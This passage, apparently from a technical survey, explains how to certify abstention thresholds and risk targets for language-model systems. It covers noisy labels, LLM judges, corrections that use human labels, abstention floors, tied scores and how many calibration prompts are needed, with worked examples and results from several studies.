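The formula explains the collapse. If a share e of labels flips at random, then m = f = e, and the observed risk is e + r(1 − 2e). At e = 10%, the observed risk is at least 10% even when every answer is right, so a threshold can pass only by chance in the sample. At e = 5%, the true risk r must be below 5.6% before any allowance for sampling error.

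*SCOPE* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models that judge which of two answers is better. With up to 20% of calibration labels flipped and a 10% risk target, the risk stayed below the target for all four judges on three benchmarks. With 20% of labels flipped, many judges gave almost no verdicts. The paper calls this the desirable way to fail, which is true when the flips are random.

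Real labellers seldom err at random. They tend to miss errors that look right, and cleaning the labels may leave those errors in place. *AutoRefine* (2026), a study of models that judge code changes, flipped 25% of the labels in two datasets and had Claude Opus 4.8 pick out the doubtful ones. The model missed 19 of the 22 failing changes that were labelled as passes in one dataset and 10 of 11 in the other. The prompt told it to favour keeping good changes, so another prompt might do better. In the second dataset, where the failures could not be seen in the code itself, it also set aside 20 of 27 correctly labelled failures. An operator who discarded those would remove known errors from the calibration set and keep the failures labelled as passes, and both effects lower the observed risk.

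### Three sets of labels for the same answers

A computer can label a database query by running it and comparing the result with the expected one. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how far this comparison can be trusted, using systems that turn English questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language.

They used 508 questions and four models fine-tuned for SQL. Each model wrote 50 candidate queries per question, and queries that returned the same result formed a group. The system answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the candidates as its score. For each of 200 random splits, they used conformal risk control to choose a threshold on half of the questions, with a 10% target for joint risk, and tested it on the other half.

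They compared three ways of deciding whether an answer is right:

- **Shipped database.** The answer must return the same result as the benchmark's reference query on the one database supplied with the benchmark. This is the usual practice, and it is lenient, because two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence.
- **Test suite.** The answer must also match the reference query on 24 to 59 further databases with the same structure but different contents.
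- **Experts.** Two SQL experts judged 1,028 distinct answers from two of the models. They had to run the queries, and they did not see the scores, the reference queries or the other labels.

With thresholds calibrated on the shipped database, switching to the test suite's labels raised the measured risk by 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points, depending on the model and on how the team split the questions. For the two models that the experts judged, the joint risk at the same thresholds was:

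| Model | Shipped database | Test suite | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The certified error rate was 10%, but experts judged that the systems returned wrong answers to 17% to 20% of questions. The stricter automatic rule was also not a safe substitute for experts, because it underestimated the risk for one model and overestimated it for the other.

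The test suite makes both kinds of label error at high rates. The experts judged 17.7% of the answers it accepted from XiYan-32B to be wrong, and 15.1% of those from Kwai-32B. They judged only about 36% of the answers it rejected to be wrong. The suite rejects about 14% of XiYan-32B's answers and 26% of Kwai-32B's. These figures imply that it accepts roughly 75% of XiYan-32B's wrong answers and 54% of Kwai-32B's (m), and rejects roughly 11% and 21% of their correct answers (f).

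Many of the false alarms come from faults in the benchmark. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case and returns an empty table, so the benchmark marks the correct number wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query, with an interval of 12.2% to 22.8%.

They also had an AI reviewer examine every answer the suite rejected, and it classed only 35% of them as real errors. When the team corrected those labels and left the accepted answers alone, the measured risk for Kwai-32B fell to 4.8%, far below the experts' 17.2%. Reviewing only the rejected answers can reveal correct answers that were wrongly rejected, but not errors that were accepted, so it can only lower the measured risk. An operator who audits labels should also check a random sample of the accepted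 answers.

The expert figures cover two models, one sampling run and one benchmark, and the team had not planned the expert risk calculation. The exact gaps may not carry over to other tasks, but they are large enough that an operator should compare an automatic check with expert labels before assuming it is accurate.

### Choosing a labeller

Expert labels are the natural standard when the right answer depends on judgement, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Automatic checks, such as running code or comparing an answer with a reference, suit tasks where the check covers everything that matters. A language-model judge is cheap and can label open-ended answers, which makes it an attractive option for labelling the whole calibration set.

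Some recent methods provide guarantees about the judge's verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set a threshold on the judge's uncertainty so that, with probability 1 − δ, the share of its verdicts that are wrong stays below a chosen limit. An uncertain judge first searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it flags the answer for a person. The operator then has to get those answers labelled, because dropping them would remove hard prompts from the calibration set. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) gives a guarantee about agreement between the judge and human annotators, and warns against treating it as an absolute guarantee of correctness.

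A limit on the judge's overall error rate only loosely limits m. If the true risk is 8% and the judge gets 5% of its verdicts wrong, all of its mistakes could be misses. It would then miss five of every eight errors, and the observed risk would be 3%. To be safe, we have to add the judge's error rate to the observed risk, which gives 3% + 5% = 8% here. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time is therefore of little use on its own when the target is 5%.

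### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A better use of a judge is to have it label a large sample and have people label a small random sample from the same population. The judge also labels the small sample, which shows how its labels differ from the people's.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate m and f from the small sample and convert the target risk into a target for the judge's labels:

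α′ = f + (1 − m − f)α.

For the judge with m = 50% and f = 1%, a 5% target becomes 3.45%, so the observed 4.9% fails. The test then subtracts a margin for sampling error, because the operator has only estimates of m, f and the observed risk:

margin = z · √[α′(1 − α′)/N + α²m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/n₀].

Here N is the number of answers that only the judge labels, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-labelled sample, and z is 1.28 for a failure probability of 10%. If N = 10,000 and humans label 500 answers, marking 40 of them wrong, the margin is 0.8 percentage points. The system passes only if the judge marks fewer than about 2.7% of answers wrong.

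For large samples, Feng and colleagues prove that this test beats using the human labels alone only if

(1 − m − f)² > [α²m(1 − m)/r + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/(1 − r)] / [r(1 − r)].

The condition is hard to meet when errors are rare. Suppose a system has a true risk of 3% and a target of 5%, and the judge catches 90% of errors. If the judge marks 2% of correct answers as wrong, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 0.88, so the operator would do better ignoring the judge. If it marks only 1% as wrong, the right side falls to 0.57 and the judge helps.

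The abstract of *Noisy but Valid* describes a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem includes an error term that vanishes only as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare. A sample of 500 human labels at a 3% risk would contain about 15 errors, very few for estimating m.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating m and f separately. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapt it to choosing thresholds. The estimate of the risk at each threshold is

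average judged loss on the large sample + average of (true loss − judged loss) on the small sample.

In the running example, the judge marks 4.9% of the large sample wrong. In the human-labelled sample of 500, people find 40 errors (8%) and the judge marks 25 answers wrong (5%). The corrected estimate adds this difference of 3 percentage points to the 4.9%, giving 7.9%. It is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's mistakes in the two samples cancel on average.

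The judge's accuracy affects only the precision of the estimate. When the judge agrees with people on most answers, the differences in the small sample are mostly zero and their average varies little. Even the poor judge in this example, with 10,000 judged answers, makes the 500 human labels about as informative as 730 human labels alone. A bad enough judge can make the estimate less precise than it would be with human labels alone.

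To certify a threshold, the operator needs an upper bound on this estimate. For losses of 0 or 1, Einbinder and colleagues add two exact binomial bounds, splitting the failure probability δ between them. One is on the share of answers the judge marks wrong, and the other is on the share of answers that are wrong but that the judge marks right. The sum is cautious because it ignores the judge's false alarms, which would lower the estimate. It still worked best in their tests when there were few human labels. With a few thousand labels, their general bound for averages was tighter.

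An image-recognition experiment with a 15% error target and δ = 10% filled in missing labels with a classifier that was right about 81% of the time. Treating those labels as true broke the guarantee. A corrected version based on a large-sample approximation missed the target in 18% of trials with 130 true labels, while the versions with exact finite-sample bounds kept the guarantee. An operator with only a hundred or so human labels should therefore use an exact bound.

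Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on toxicity and safety datasets, mostly with small open-weight models. They found that prediction-powered methods typically certified safe systems more often than their own test did. Their test has the advantage of reporting m and f, so the operator can see whether the judge's problem is misses or false alarms. Prediction-powered inference is usually the better default for choosing a threshold.

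### When labellers disagree

Both corrections treat the human labels as the truth, but people also disagree. The two SQL experts agreed on whether an answer was wrong for 97.9% of items, but some questions were too vague to have one right answer. Liu and colleagues recalculated the gap between the expert risk and the risk on the shipped database's labels under nine ways of treating vague questions and expert disagreements. The gap ranged from 6.2 to 11.9 percentage points across the two models. Disagreement is likely to be greater for a harm filter, because annotators may disagree about what counts as harmful.

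The operator should fix the rule for disputed cases before looking at the results. The cautious choice is to count an answer as wrong if any annotator marks it wrong. Suppose two annotators each mark 26 of 860 answers wrong, and 20 answers are marked wrong by both. This rule gives 32 errors, or 3.7%, and a p-value of about 0.05 against a 5% target. The threshold still passes at δ = 10%, and the result holds by either annotator's standard.

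The loss can also be the share of annotators who call the answer wrong. Conformal risk control accepts any loss between 0 and 1, so it can use these fractions directly for joint risk. They don't work with the binomial p-value, which requires each answer to be marked either right or wrong.

### Prompts the model or the score has already seen

Even with perfect labels, the calibration risk can be too low if the model saw the calibration questions and their answers during training. The model may answer those questions correctly and confidently from memory, which makes the calibration set look easier than deployment. Suppose half of the answered calibration questions were in the training data, and the model gets 1% of those wrong and 7% of the rest. The calibration risk is then 4%, but the risk on new questions in deployment is 7%.

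Feng and colleagues list this problem, known as contamination, among the reasons public test scores can mislead. The operator cannot easily correct it by weighting, because they rarely know which questions were in the training data. Recent private traffic and questions written after the model's training data ends are safer than a public benchmark.

The score can memorise calibration prompts in the same way. Suppose a system gets 8% of 1,000 calibration prompts wrong, and its score is learned from those prompts and their labels. A flexible enough score could give every wrong answer a lower value than any right answer. The operator would then find a threshold that admits all 920 right answers and no wrong ones. On new prompts, the score might be no better than chance, in which case the selective risk would be 8%.

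The operator therefore has to use separate prompts to fit the score and to tune anything else using labels. Feng and colleagues require a separate validation set for choosing the judge, or a correction for multiple tests if the same data is used twice. Einbinder and colleagues need extra held-out data to tune the weight given to the judge's labels if the guarantee is to hold exactly in finite samples.

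Splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for calibration, but the effect can be modest. Salem and colleagues compared separate and shared data for the successive thresholds in their hierarchical method. On the science questions, separate data lowered the answer rate by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model. They detected no significant difference in how often the two versions missed the target, though only the version with separate data has an unconditional guarantee. Thresholds have little capacity to memorise the data, but a learned score has far more, so this result does not justify fitting one on the calibration prompts.

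Separate prompts do not solve the problem if the score and the labels share a flaw. In the SQL study, the databases used to group the queries could also supply the labels. For all four models, each of the four scores based on those groups predicted correctness better when the labels came from the same databases as the groups. With the suite's labels, XiYan-32B's score built on the suite was 8.3 points ahead of the one built on the shipped database, on a 0-to-100 measure of ranking quality. With the experts' labels, it was only 1.5 points ahead, with an interval that included zero. Using one judge for both the confidence score and the label carries the same risk, because an error the judge misses will receive a high score and a label of "right".

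## Whether any threshold can meet the target

Calibration can fail because the operator has too few labels, which the next section covers, or because no threshold meets the target however many prompts the operator labels. To isolate the second problem, suppose the operator knows the true loss on every deployment prompt.

A threshold can meet a target and still be useless. A system that never answers has a joint risk of zero, and a harm filter that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Under the hierarchical method of Salem and colleagues, the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B answered only 8.4% of a set of science questions, and its excess risk in the worst group was zero. They point out that a group with no answers cannot add to this measure, so the measure means little without the answer rate. An operator should therefore choose the lowest acceptable answer rate when setting the target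 risk.

### The abstention floor

Kotte derives a limit on selective risk that applies to every score. Let μ be the base risk (the average loss when the system answers every prompt), p the answer rate and M the largest possible loss. The base risk has two parts, one from the prompts the system would answer and one from those it would withhold. If selective risk meets the target, the first part is at most αp. The second is at most M(1 − p), which it reaches if every withheld answer would have been as bad as possible. So

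μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p),

which rearranges to

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α).

Kotte's main example is named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The loss is 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names the model finds. On a set of news articles, a 72-billion-parameter model had μ = 0.24, so with α = 10% and M = 1 it must withhold at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of its outputs. A 3-billion-parameter model had μ = 0.42 and must withhold at least 35.6%.

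When each answer is either right or wrong, a perfect score reaches the floor exactly. If 24 of every 100 answers are wrong, a threshold on that score withholds 15.6 of the wrong ones, leaving 8.4 wrong answers among the 84.4 released, which is 10%.

Kotte calculated the floor for eight datasets at α = 10%, averaging over five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters:

| Task | Dataset | Base risk | Minimum share withheld |
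|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | CoNLL-2003 (news) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Named entities | Few-NERD (Wikipedia) | 54.0% | 48.9% |
| Named entities | WNUT-17 (social media) | 48.0% | 42.2% |
| Open questions | TriviaQA | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Open questions | NQ Open | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| Multiple choice | MMLU, science and maths | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Multiple choice | MMLU, humanities | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Data extraction | JSON-Extract | 3.3% | 0% |

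These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would have lower base risks. The formula holds for any model and any way of choosing which prompts to withhold, so a better statistical bound or a different weighting of the calibration prompts cannot get below the floor it gives. If μ is at most α, the floor is zero and the system can answer everything.

In practice the operator has to estimate μ. With 1,000 labelled prompts, α = 10% and δ = 10%, Kotte subtracts 4.3 percentage points from the floor to allow for sampling error.

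The floor also depends on M. Suppose every output has a loss between 0.20 and 0.30, with an average of 0.24. The floor is 15.6% with M = 1 and 70% with M = 0.30, but the system must actually withhold everything, because no output has a loss below 0.10. Kotte suggests estimating M from held-out data, but the largest loss in a sample may be smaller than the largest possible loss, and too small an M overstates the floor, which M = 1 never does.

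Joint risk has a lower floor, (μ − α)/M, and the operator can meet any positive joint-risk target even with a useless score. If μ = 24%, answering a random 41.7% of prompts gives a joint risk of 10%, but 24% of the answers are wrong. A low joint risk is therefore not evidence that the score reduces selective risk.

### The lowest achievable target

The floor assumes the system withholds the worst answers first, but a real score ranks answers imperfectly. If the score carries no information about correctness, the answers above any threshold are as error-prone as the rest. Selective risk then equals μ at every threshold, and no threshold can meet a target below μ.

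Most scores fall between perfect and useless. Here is a hypothetical system with a base risk of 24%, measured over 10,000 prompts:

| Threshold | Answers | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 180 | 6.0% |
| 0.90 | 5,000 | 325 | 6.5% |
| 0.80 | 7,000 | 560 | 8.0% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 2,400 | 24.0% |

These figures can be plotted as a curve, with answer rate on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. At the right-hand end the system answers everything, so selective risk equals μ, which is 24%. As the threshold tightens, the risk drops steeply to 8%, flattens out, reaches its lowest point of 6% at an answer rate of 30%, and then climbs back to 8% because some of the most confident answers are wrong. A useless score would give a flat line at 24%, while a perfect score would reach zero risk at an answer rate of 76%.

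The lowest achievable target is the lowest point on the curve, here 6%. No threshold in the table meets a 5% target, although the abstention floor for 5% is only 20%. If an operator needs the system to answer at least 70% of prompts, the lowest achievable target is 8%, because the system answers too few prompts at points further left on the curve.

Selective risk at a threshold is the average error rate of the answers scoring above it. So if answers at every score are wrong at least 8% of the time, no threshold can bring the risk down to 5%. Checking only the highest scores isn't enough, because answers with lower scores can bring the average down. In the table, the top 1,000 answers have an 8% error rate, but the next 2,000 have a 5% error rate.

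Kotte's 72-billion-parameter model seems to have had an almost flat curve. At a 10% target, the floor of 15.6% left room to answer up to 84% of the news prompts, but the model failed to certify. It certified at 25%, just above its base risk of 24%, and answered everything at 30%. Kotte had only two scores for this model, both based on the probabilities of the words it generated. On this dataset, averaged across models, those scores ranked a good output above a bad one about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This poor ranking explains the failure at 10% better than the floor does, although Kotte mostly attributes failures at strict targets to the floor.

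Results from Salem and colleagues also show a gap between the floor and what a system achieves. For their science questions, I have calculated the floor from the base risk of each model and set it beside the share that a single threshold withheld at a 10% target:

| Model | Base risk | Floor | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 2.9% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 8.4% | 30.5% |
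| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 13.7% | 70.6% |

Some of the gap is the margin for sampling error, since Salem and colleagues calibrated on about 586 questions. But that margin cannot explain why Gemma withheld so much more than Llama. They note that Gemma spreads its probability widely across the options, even when it answers correctly. A threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so this spread alone would not matter. Gemma withheld more because its wrong answers score as high as its right ones.

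They also tried several scores on Qwen3-4B with the same questions, so the base risk and the floor stayed the same. The system answered 84.9% of questions when the score was the probability of the chosen option, and 5.0% when the score came from a simple classifier trained to predict correctness.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered essentially none of the questions at α = 10%. Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.1% with a single threshold. Salem and colleagues attribute the first two results to the models' base risk, which was above 56%. But at a base risk of 56%, the abstention floor is only 51%, so a perfect score would have let the system answer nearly half the questions. The models' most confident answers must also have been wrong too often, or too few of them were reliable enough to certify. The team had to relax the target to 30% before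 these models answered enough questions to compare calibration methods.

### Tied scores

A score with few distinct values gives the operator few thresholds to choose from. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing and received only 10 different values. They wanted to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. One threshold flagged 0.1% of them and caught 56.4% of the malicious emails, a category that included ordinary spam. The next possible threshold flagged 1.5% and caught 88.7%.

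Tuning the threshold in the usual way on validation data selected the second option, which missed the target. Conformal calibration, which used 2,000 legitimate emails, selected the first. Meeting a 1% target with this score therefore lowers recall from 0.887 to 0.564. Calibration selected the same threshold for every target tested from 0.1% to 1%, so changing the target within that range did not affect recall. A fine-tuned BERT classifier, an older and much smaller language model, produced 1,176 distinct score values and caught 99.5% of malicious emails while flagging 0.6% of legitimate ones.

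Rescaling the probabilities with temperature scaling or isotonic regression, two standard ways to make stated probabilities more accurate, doesn't help because neither can separate emails with identical scores. The operator needs new information about each email. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three scores per email, which produced 105 distinct values and caught 73.2% of malicious emails while flagging 0.5% of legitimate ones. A single random run had 33 distinct values but caught only 28.5%, so more values don't help if the extra detail is noise.

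Breaking ties at random also raised recall, to 80.0%, with about 1.1% of legitimate emails flagged in the test. But 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, so the system might flag an email one time and pass the identical email the next. Bista and colleagues prefer repeatable decisions, and they advise rejecting a scorer if meeting the target lowers recall too much.

Ties limit question-answering systems in the same way. If a model assigns full confidence to its answers on 60% of prompts and 8% of those answers are wrong, the operator cannot pick out the better ones by raising the threshold, so the curve stops at an answer rate of 60%.

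### Questions with no acceptable answer

When a system returns a set of sampled answers, a lenient cut-off is the safe choice because it keeps more candidates. But if none of the samples is acceptable, even keeping all of them cannot help.

Suppose a model produces no acceptable answer for 60 of 1,000 calibration questions, even after ten attempts at each. The overall failure rate is then at least 6% at every cut-off. *Beyond Surface Statistics* therefore gives a minimum α, which Wang and colleagues call the minimum manageable risk level. With k such questions among N, this minimum is k/(N + 1), here 60/1,001. But the paper's rule for choosing the cut-off adds one imaginary failure, so a finite cut-off requires α to be at least (k + 1)/(N + 1), here about 6.1%.

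*SAFER*, by a different team of Wang and colleagues, also allows for sampling error. When setting how many times to ask each question, it compares the target α with an upper confidence bound on the share of questions left with no acceptable answer. In the example, if the operator allows at most ten samples per question and δ = 10%, that bound is about 7.1%, so SAFER would accept a target of 8% and refuse one of 5%. The paper calls this refusal an abstention, although it applies to the target for the whole system rather than to a single question. The team's conference slides use the clearer word "infeasible".

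Drawing more samples can lower this limit, but only for questions the model sometimes gets right. Letting the system abstain would remove the limit only if abstentions no longer counted as failures, which would change the guarantee.

### What the procedures return when nothing passes

Learn Then Test returns the set of thresholds that passed. If none passed, the set is empty and there is no threshold to deploy. Kotte's version then reports "no certification". The operator has to decide beforehand what the software will do with an empty result. Withholding every answer is safe. Loading a default of 0.5 or keeping last month's threshold would put an uncertified threshold into service without anyone having chosen to do so.

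Salem and colleagues use a more elaborate fallback. If a group of prompts has no certified threshold, the system tries the threshold of the wider group containing it, and abstains only if that one also fails or rejects the prompt. Easier prompts in the wider group could offset a difficult group's high risk in the average, so they calibrate the wider group's threshold on the prompts that its subgroups have left unanswered, which tend to be harder. The fallback threshold controls the average risk over those leftover prompts, but it doesn't guarantee the target for each failed group separately.

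Conformal risk control, by contrast, falls back to its strictest setting. Its guarantee then depends on the original proof's assumption that the loss at that setting never exceeds α. For joint risk, the strictest setting is to answer nothing, which satisfies the assumption. For a system that returns sets of answers, it is to keep every sampled candidate. In the example with 60 hopeless questions out of 1,000, keeping every candidate still fails about 6% of the time, so the guarantee does not hold for a 5% target even though the software returns a cut-off. An operator should therefore check whether the returned threshold satisfied the inequality.

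Certification can fail even when some threshold meets the target. The estimated curve helps show whether one does. If its lowest point is clearly above α, more labels are unlikely to help. If it dips below α but the tests still fail, the problem may be too few labels.

### Remedies

A better model has a lower base risk, which lowers the floor. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Kotte found that average base risk fell from 49% at 3 billion parameters to 43% at 7 billion and 36% at 14 billion. On TriviaQA, the floor for a 10% target fell from 50.0% with the smallest model to 18.9% with the 72-billion-parameter model.

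A better score does not change the floor but can bring the system closer to it. Kotte's strongest general-purpose score was self-consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the main answer. On TriviaQA it ranked right answers above wrong ones 82% of the time, compared with 62% for a score based on the model's preference between its top two next words. Self-consistency requires ten extra generations per prompt. Combining existing scores improved the ranking by an average of only 0.4 percentage points and never certified a case in which every individual score had failed. An operator with a poor score should therefore look for a new source of evidence before trying to combine existing scores.

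Narrowing the scope works when the errors are concentrated in prompts the system can recognise. The models in Kotte's table had a base risk of 3% on data extraction and 80% on NQ Open, so a product that offered both could drop question answering and keep data extraction. The rule for excluding prompts has to use something the score doesn't already capture, such as topic or language. Salem and colleagues defined "easy" questions by the model's own confidence. When they calibrated and tested only on those questions, the system answered all of them with a risk of 0.8%, but restricting a system to them would amount to setting a stricter threshold.

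Human review lets users get an answer even when the system withholds its own. By the floor, a service with 10,000 prompts a day must send at least 1,556 to people when μ = 24% and α = 10%. The actual number depends on the score. In the hypothetical table, a threshold of 0.80 sends 3,000 prompts to people and leaves 7,000 answers with an 8% error rate. If the reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 2% = 6.2%. Reviewing the withheld prompts does not change the 8% error rate for users who receive the system's own answers. To meet a 5% target for those users, people would have to check the released answers too.

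Raising α takes the least effort of the remedies, but it is also the easiest to abuse. At α = 40%, Kotte's best bound certified 28% of the combinations of model, dataset and score on named entities, 13% on open questions and 19% on multiple choice. Kotte considers such targets useful for triage, which is reasonable if a person checks the output afterwards, but few users would accept that error rate in a final answer.

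Costs can help to set an upper limit on α. Kotte proposes an optimal α equal to the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of an error. If an abstention costs £5 in staff time and a wrong answer costs £50, α is 10%. At that error rate, ten answers save £50 in staff time and cost £50 in errors, so the system is no better than one that never answers. The ratio is the break-even probability of error for a single prompt. As a target for the average over all answers, it is the highest α that could be worth accepting, and a sensible target is lower.

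The operator should not deploy the system for that task if none of these options is acceptable, or if a threshold meets the target only because the system answers almost nothing.

### Choosing a new target after a failure

The usual guarantee limits the chance of a false pass to δ for a target chosen in advance. It does not cover an operator whose system fails at 5% and who then tries 6%, 7% and 8% on the same calibration prompts and reports the first target that passes. A lower target can pass because the sample was unusually lucky, so reporting the lowest passing target makes a false pass more likely. If six targets are each tested at δ = 10%, the chance of at least one false pass is only guaranteed to be at most 60% without further assumptions.

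One solution is to apply the Bonferroni correction to the upper confidence bounds, so that they hold for every candidate threshold at once. With 20 candidates, each bound allows an error probability of δ/20, and all 20 true risks are below their bounds with probability at least 1 − δ. The operator can then look at all the bounds before choosing a target and any threshold whose bound meets it.

This flexibility makes each bound looser. In the scan described earlier, a threshold of 0.80 gave 26 errors in 860 answers. With δ = 10%, the upper bound on the selective risk at that threshold is about 3.9% if the operator fixed it in advance, and about 4.9% if it is one of 20 candidates.

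Alternatively, an operator can use the failed calibration set to choose a new target and then run the test on fresh prompts from the same population. The same applies to an operator who tries a new score after a failure.

It is better to check whether any threshold can meet the target before opening the calibration set. The operator can estimate the base risk and draw the selective-risk curve on the prompts set aside for tuning, then choose the score, the target and the minimum answer rate. These steps use none of the failure probability δ, so the calibration prompts can then test a single target at the full δ.

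## How many calibration prompts are needed

Even when some threshold meets the target, the operator needs enough labelled prompts to show it. With too few, a valid procedure is still safe, but it rejects thresholds that meet the target, so the system answers less often than it could.

### The smallest sample that can pass

In the easiest case, the sample contains no errors, and the condition for passing under conformal risk control reduces to 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. The operator then needs n ≥ 1/α − 1 prompts.

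A high-probability test needs more. If the true selective risk were exactly α, the chance of m right answers in a row would be (1 − α)^m. The threshold passes only if that chance is at most δ, which gives

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

| Target risk α | Conformal risk control: prompts | High-probability test, δ = 5%: answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

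At δ = 5% the last column is close to 3/α. A stricter δ raises the minimum only slightly, because the minimum depends on the logarithm of δ. At α = 5%, moving from δ = 10% to 5% raises it from 45 answers to 59. A stricter α raises it much more. At δ = 5%, a target harm rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 answers with no harmful outputs.

For selective risk, the last column counts only answers at the threshold under test, not abstentions, so a system that answers 30% of prompts at a strict threshold needs about 200 prompts to produce 59 answers.

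### Room for some errors

These minimums are a poor basis for planning, because even a good system makes some mistakes. A system with a true risk of 3% gets 59 answers right in a row only 17% of the time, and one with a true risk of 1% would still fail 45% of calibrations.

The operator should therefore plan for a sample large enough that a good system would usually pass. With α = 5% and δ = 5%, an 80% chance of passing takes about 120 answers if the true risk is 1%, 250 if it is 2%, 630 if it is 3% and 2,700 if it is 4%. Halving the gap between the true risk and the target roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. The operator can make a rough estimate of the true risk from the prompts set aside for tuning.

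In the running example, the system answers 860 of 1,000 calibration prompts and gets 26 wrong. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on selective risk, which is the highest true risk that the test cannot rule out, is about 4.2% at δ = 5%, so the threshold passes. It would have passed with up to 32 errors. With 200 prompts, the same system gives 172 answers and gets about 5 wrong. The sample error rate is nearly the same, but the upper bound is about 6%, so the threshold fails. With 172 answers, the threshold passes only if there are at most 3 errors, which would happen in less than a quarter of calibrations of this system.

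### Four upper bounds for the same errors

The binomial bound does not cover fractional losses, such as 1 minus an F1 score, so the operator needs a more general bound for those. Kotte compared three such bounds, in which m is the number of answers and R̂ is their average loss.

Hoeffding's bound uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1:

R̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

It allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4, which occurs when half of the losses are 0 and half are 1. When 3% of answers are wrong, the variance is only about 0.03, so most of the margin is unnecessary.

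The empirical Bernstein bound measures the variance in the sample, σ̂², and adds a term to cover the chance that the sample understates it:

R̂ + √(2σ̂² ln(2/δ)/m) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

The third method treats the test as a series of bets against the claim that the true risk is at least α. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by 1 + κ(α − loss), where κ is the size of the bet. If the true risk is α or higher, the bets lose or break even on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so a wealth of 20 is enough to certify the threshold at δ = 5%.

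Suppose the operator fixes κ at 0.4 in advance. With α = 5%, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.02 and a wrong one by 0.62. After 834 right answers and 26 wrong ones, the wealth is about 60, so the threshold passes. In the smaller sample, 167 right answers and 5 wrong ones raise the wealth to only 2.5.

Kotte's version sets each bet from the losses seen so far and caps it at 0.5. The result depends on the order of the data, so an operator could shuffle the answers until they passed. To prevent this, Kotte runs the bets in 22 orders chosen beforehand and keeps the lowest final wealth.

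Here are the bounds for the running example at δ = 5%, with the number of error-free answers each would need:

| Bound | 26 wrong in 860 | 5 wrong in 172 | Error-free answers for a 5% target | Error-free answers for a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 4.2% | 6.0% | 59 | 299 |
| Betting, κ = 0.4 | 4.7% | 8.0% | 152 | 751 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 5.6% | 11.4% | 174 | 862 |
| Hoeffding | 7.2% | 12.2% | 600 | 14,979 |

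Only the exact binomial and betting bounds certify the larger sample at 5%. The exact binomial bound is the natural choice for right-or-wrong losses, and the other three are useful when the loss is fractional.

Kotte tested 179 combinations of model, dataset and score, each at targets of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% with δ = 10%, for a total of 716 tests. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. Bernstein certified every test that Hoeffding did, and betting certified every test that Bernstein did. Kotte writes Hoeffding's bound with ln(2/δ), which is slightly looser than a one-sided test requires, so the comparison puts Hoeffding at a slight disadvantage.

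Most of the gains came from tests where the losses varied little. In the 88 tests with a sample variance below 0.1, Hoeffding certified 47, Bernstein 65 and betting 72. In the other 628, they certified 4, 7 and 8. Most failures came from high base risk and weak scores, which no bound can fix. A tighter bound changed the answer rate only slightly. In the 51 tests that all three bounds certified, the system withheld 7.6% of outputs under Hoeffding, 6.9% under Bernstein and 6.2% under betting.

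The choice of bound matters more when labels are scarce. With only 10% of the data used for calibration, the Hoeffding bound certified 1.1% of the tests, the Bernstein bound 1.9% and the betting bound 4.2%. The betting bound certified more tests with 25% of the data than the Hoeffding bound did with 70%.

At lenient targets the order partly reverses. Out of 179 combinations at α = 30%, Hoeffding certified 42, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. At α = 40% the counts were 57, 55 and 48, in the same order. As the error rate approaches one half, the variance of a right-or-wrong loss approaches its maximum of 1/4, so measuring the variance barely tightens the bound, while Bernstein's extra term remains. Kotte proves that at δ = 10% this reversal can only happen at targets above about 17%. Few operators would accept a target that high for final answers, so betting is the better default for fractional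 losses.

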